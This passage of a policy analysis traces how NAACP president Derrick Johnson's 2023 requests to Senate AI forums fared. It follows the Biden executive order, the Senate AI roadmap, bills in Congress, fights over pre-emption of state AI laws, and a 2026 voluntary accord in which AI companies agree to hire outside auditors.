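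These arguments count most against a licensing system, which could delay every new model while officials reviewed it. A source in the room told Axios of some scepticism about licensing, which Johnson had not requested. Auditing a hiring tool would not delay a cancer test, although regular audits would be harder for small companies to afford than for large companies. Doerr's medical examples are also compatible with Johnson's concern, because a tool that is 94% accurate overall may be less accurate for Black patients.

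Doerr listed bias among the challenges AI brings. Venkatasubramanian told TIME he was pleasantly surprised by how forcefully people from business argued for regulation.

### Two shows of hands and $32 billion

At the first forum, Schumer asked everyone whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and "every single person raised their hand," according to *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI* (Jalonick, 2024). TIME reports that he asked whether some sort of legislation was needed, which is a different question because someone can want the government to oversee AI under existing laws without wanting a new one.

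At the second forum, Schumer asked who agreed that AI innovation would need significant federal funding. Venkatasubramanian told TIME that all hands went up, which would include Johnson's.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion a year in 2026. After the second forum, Rounds gave a later schedule of $8 billion in the next year, $16 billion in the year after and $32 billion in the third, or $56 billion in total. The Senate AI roadmap also calls for at least $32 billion a year. Jalonick reported the roadmap's figure as $32 billion over three years, a little over half of Rounds's total.

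The forums publicised this figure, but it came from an earlier commission's recommendation. Two participants had helped to write that recommendation, Eric Schmidt as the commission's chair and Ylli Bajraktari as its executive director. Although every participant raised a hand, Congress had not passed the emergency spending proposed in the roadmap when its term ended in January 2025.

### Biden's executive order

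President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, six days after the second forum, and Johnson attended the signing at the White House. In an NAACP statement that day, he praised the order but called it "just the beginning". He wanted its safeguards to cover all the issues that matter most to Black Americans, "especially voting rights".

The order partly met his requests. It directed the Justice Department to coordinate enforcement of civil rights law in cases involving AI, and HUD to write guidance on tenant screening. It also required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, although CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, notes that the order relied heavily on voluntary commitments.

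The second forum almost certainly did not prompt the order. Officials had been working on it for months, and TIME reported before the signing that they expected to issue it within a week.

Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order was a poor substitute for the lasting federal rules Johnson had asked the senators for, because a new president can cancel a predecessor's order alone but needs Congress to repeal a law.

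### The Senate AI roadmap

The four hosts published their roadmap in May 2024 and passed it to the Senate's committees, which would have to write any bills. The roadmap touches on most of Johnson's requests, usually in weaker terms.

| Johnson's request | The hosts' recommendation |
|---|---|
| Federal oversight | Apply existing civil rights and consumer protection laws to AI, and consider looking for gaps in them |
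| Representative training data | Write legislation to ensure that financial companies use "accurate and representative data", and consider promoting such data in health care |
| Transparency | Consider a law on what companies must tell the public, provided that it does "not inhibit innovation" |
| Third-party audits | Support the development of auditing standards, with no requirement to hire an auditor |
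| Accountability for harm | Consider whether developers and users of AI need new or clearer liability standards |
| Protection of voters | Mark AI-generated election content, encourage companies to guard against false content, fund local election offices and consider a public education campaign |

The passage on bias is especially cautious. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wrote that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact", the legal term for a practice that harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. The senators did not say whether they shared these concerns. They encouraged committees to explore how AI may affect parts of the population differently, "both positively and negatively". They did not mention race, although Schumer had named racial bias in his speech after the second forum.

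The hosts were much more specific about money. Their list of priorities for emergency funding includes computer chips, robotics and "grand challenge" research competitions, but nothing for the agencies that enforce civil rights law. They also supported a federal privacy law, but discrimination was not among the five issues they said it should address. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which the NAACP had already endorsed, included civil rights protections and could have served as a model.

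Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads a digital rights group and attended the same forum as Johnson, told Jalonick that "it's not enough to focus on investment and innovation" and that the country needed guardrails. No response from the NAACP is known.

The roadmap is more clearly connected to the forums than anything else that followed, because the hosts wrote that the forums had helped inform it. It is much harder to trace any part of it to Johnson, because several other participants also raised bias and the hosts devoted a forum to uses such as lending and health care.

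Relying on existing law also made the recommendations vulnerable to a change of administration. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The audits Johnson wanted mostly find this type of discrimination, since they compare results across groups and cannot show intent. People can still sue on their own under some civil rights laws, but they would first have to find out that a tool had treated them unfairly.

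### Bills in Congress

On the day the roadmap came out, the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI and elections. One would have banned deceptive AI content meant to influence federal elections, another would have required disclaimers on political advertisements that use AI, and the third would have created voluntary guidelines for election offices. Schumer, who controlled the Senate's schedule, called them some of its "highest priorities" that year, but the full Senate did not pass any of them before the 2024 election or in the weeks after it.

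The bills would have met only part of Johnson's request. The ban covered AI-generated images, audio and video about candidates, so it would not have applied to a text message with the wrong election date, the first kind of disinformation he described. Senators had already introduced the ban in September 2023, the month before he spoke.

The AI Civil Rights Act matches Johnson's requests much better. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in September 2024. It would ban AI systems that discriminate in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and credit, and would require independent audits of systems that could plausibly cause harm. Johnson left open who would enforce such rules, and the bill gives that role to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state officials and people who sue on their own behalf. Democrats reintroduced the bill in the next Congress, but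 it has not become law.

The bill shows that Johnson's ideas had support in Congress, but it isn't evidence that his statement persuaded anyone. It came eleven months after his forum, and civil rights groups had campaigned for such protections for years.

### The fight over state laws

With Congress stalled, states became the main source of new AI rules. State legislators had introduced 191 AI bills in 2023 by September, according to a trade group's count that TIME reported. Republicans in Congress, and later the Trump administration, tried to override such laws, a step lawyers call *pre-emption*.

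The first big attempt was a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation in the 2025 budget bill. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) reports that the NAACP and more than 50 other civil rights organisations wrote to senators urging them to remove it. They argued that it would end states' efforts to deal with problems such as algorithmic discrimination. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze, and Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) confirms that the final law did not contain it. The letter was one of many influences, since Republican state officials had also objected.

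By November, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt through the annual defence bill, according to Alvarez's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025). Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

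Johnson opposed the order because it offered no enforceable federal protections to replace the state ones. "Federal leadership should raise the floor for civil rights and equity," he said in the Lawyers' Committee's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order*. This is consistent with his 2023 request for federal rules, because he wanted Congress to set a minimum that states could add to, and the order removed state rules without setting one. The NAACP (2025) took the same position earlier that month on two federal bills on children's online safety, which it said would override stronger state protections.

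The administration's argument resembles the investors' case at the forum. David Sacks, a technology investor who had led Trump's AI policy, wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", CGTN reported. A company that sells one hiring tool in fifty states could face fifty sets of rules, and small companies would struggle most. This supports having one national standard, but it doesn't justify leaving discrimination out of that standard.

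Colorado shows how pressure can weaken a state law even if no court overturns it. In 2024 it passed the country's broadest law against algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued. The state replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with one based mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

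Other states also retreated from broad rules on bias. Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that governors vetoed or derailed some of the earlier bills, including efforts to hold developers accountable for bias. Legislators have since proposed narrower bills on subjects such as employers' use of AI and how chatbots treat children.

A House draft from June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). By late November, the leading bill was the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers covering openness about risks, third-party audits and incident reporting.

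The bill would keep general laws and rules for companies that use AI, so it threatens Johnson's audits less directly than it seems to. New York City's audit law applies to employers, so it would probably survive unless courts read "developer" very broadly. On 19 November, Trahan proposed also keeping state laws that are more protective than the bill. Her version is close to Johnson's idea of a federal floor, and Democrats will control the House from January 2027. But none of the three areas is specifically about discrimination.

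### What the new outside auditors will check

The outside auditors that six AI companies have promised to hire will probably not look for discrimination. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX made the promise in an accord with Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes the auditors' task as monitoring "model safety" and does not mention bias or civil rights.

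Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's passages on company controls and audits. Companies must monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An auditor then assesses whether those controls work as intended. The word "like" would allow a company to add discrimination to the list. If it doesn't, the auditor would have no discrimination controls to check, and the company could pass even if its model ranked Black job applicants unfairly.

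The accord also covers only companies that build the most advanced models. Much of the harm that Johnson described comes from employers, landlords and police using AI systems that are often much simpler.

Companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire the auditors, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitments are voluntary. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Johnson had asked for federal oversight in 2023 because he thought the companies would not police themselves.

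### The NAACP's own position

The NAACP's resolution *Ensuring Representation and Eliminating Bias in Artificial Intelligence* goes further than Johnson's written statement. The NAACP's website gives no date for the resolution, so it is unclear whether it shaped his statement or followed it. Both call for representative training data and for teaching people about disinformation. The resolution also covers health care, education, the rights of Black artists and support for workers who lose their jobs to AI. It opposes any use of AI in housing, lending and other decisions where the technology risks repeating past injustices.

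The two also differ on who should do the audits. Johnson asked for third-party verification, which private firms could provide, while the resolution calls for regular audits "by government entities". A government auditor would not depend on fees from the company it was checking, but it would need staff and expertise. New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law suggests an agency may not have enough of either.

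Johnson has since focused more on AI's data centers. At a three-day NAACP summit in December 2025, he spoke against the pollution and higher electricity bills that these centers can bring to Black and low-income communities (NAACP, 2025). He hasn't turned against AI itself, and CES's *Derrick Johnson* lists him as a speaker at the consumer electronics trade show in January 2026, in a session on how organisations use AI to widen access to opportunity.
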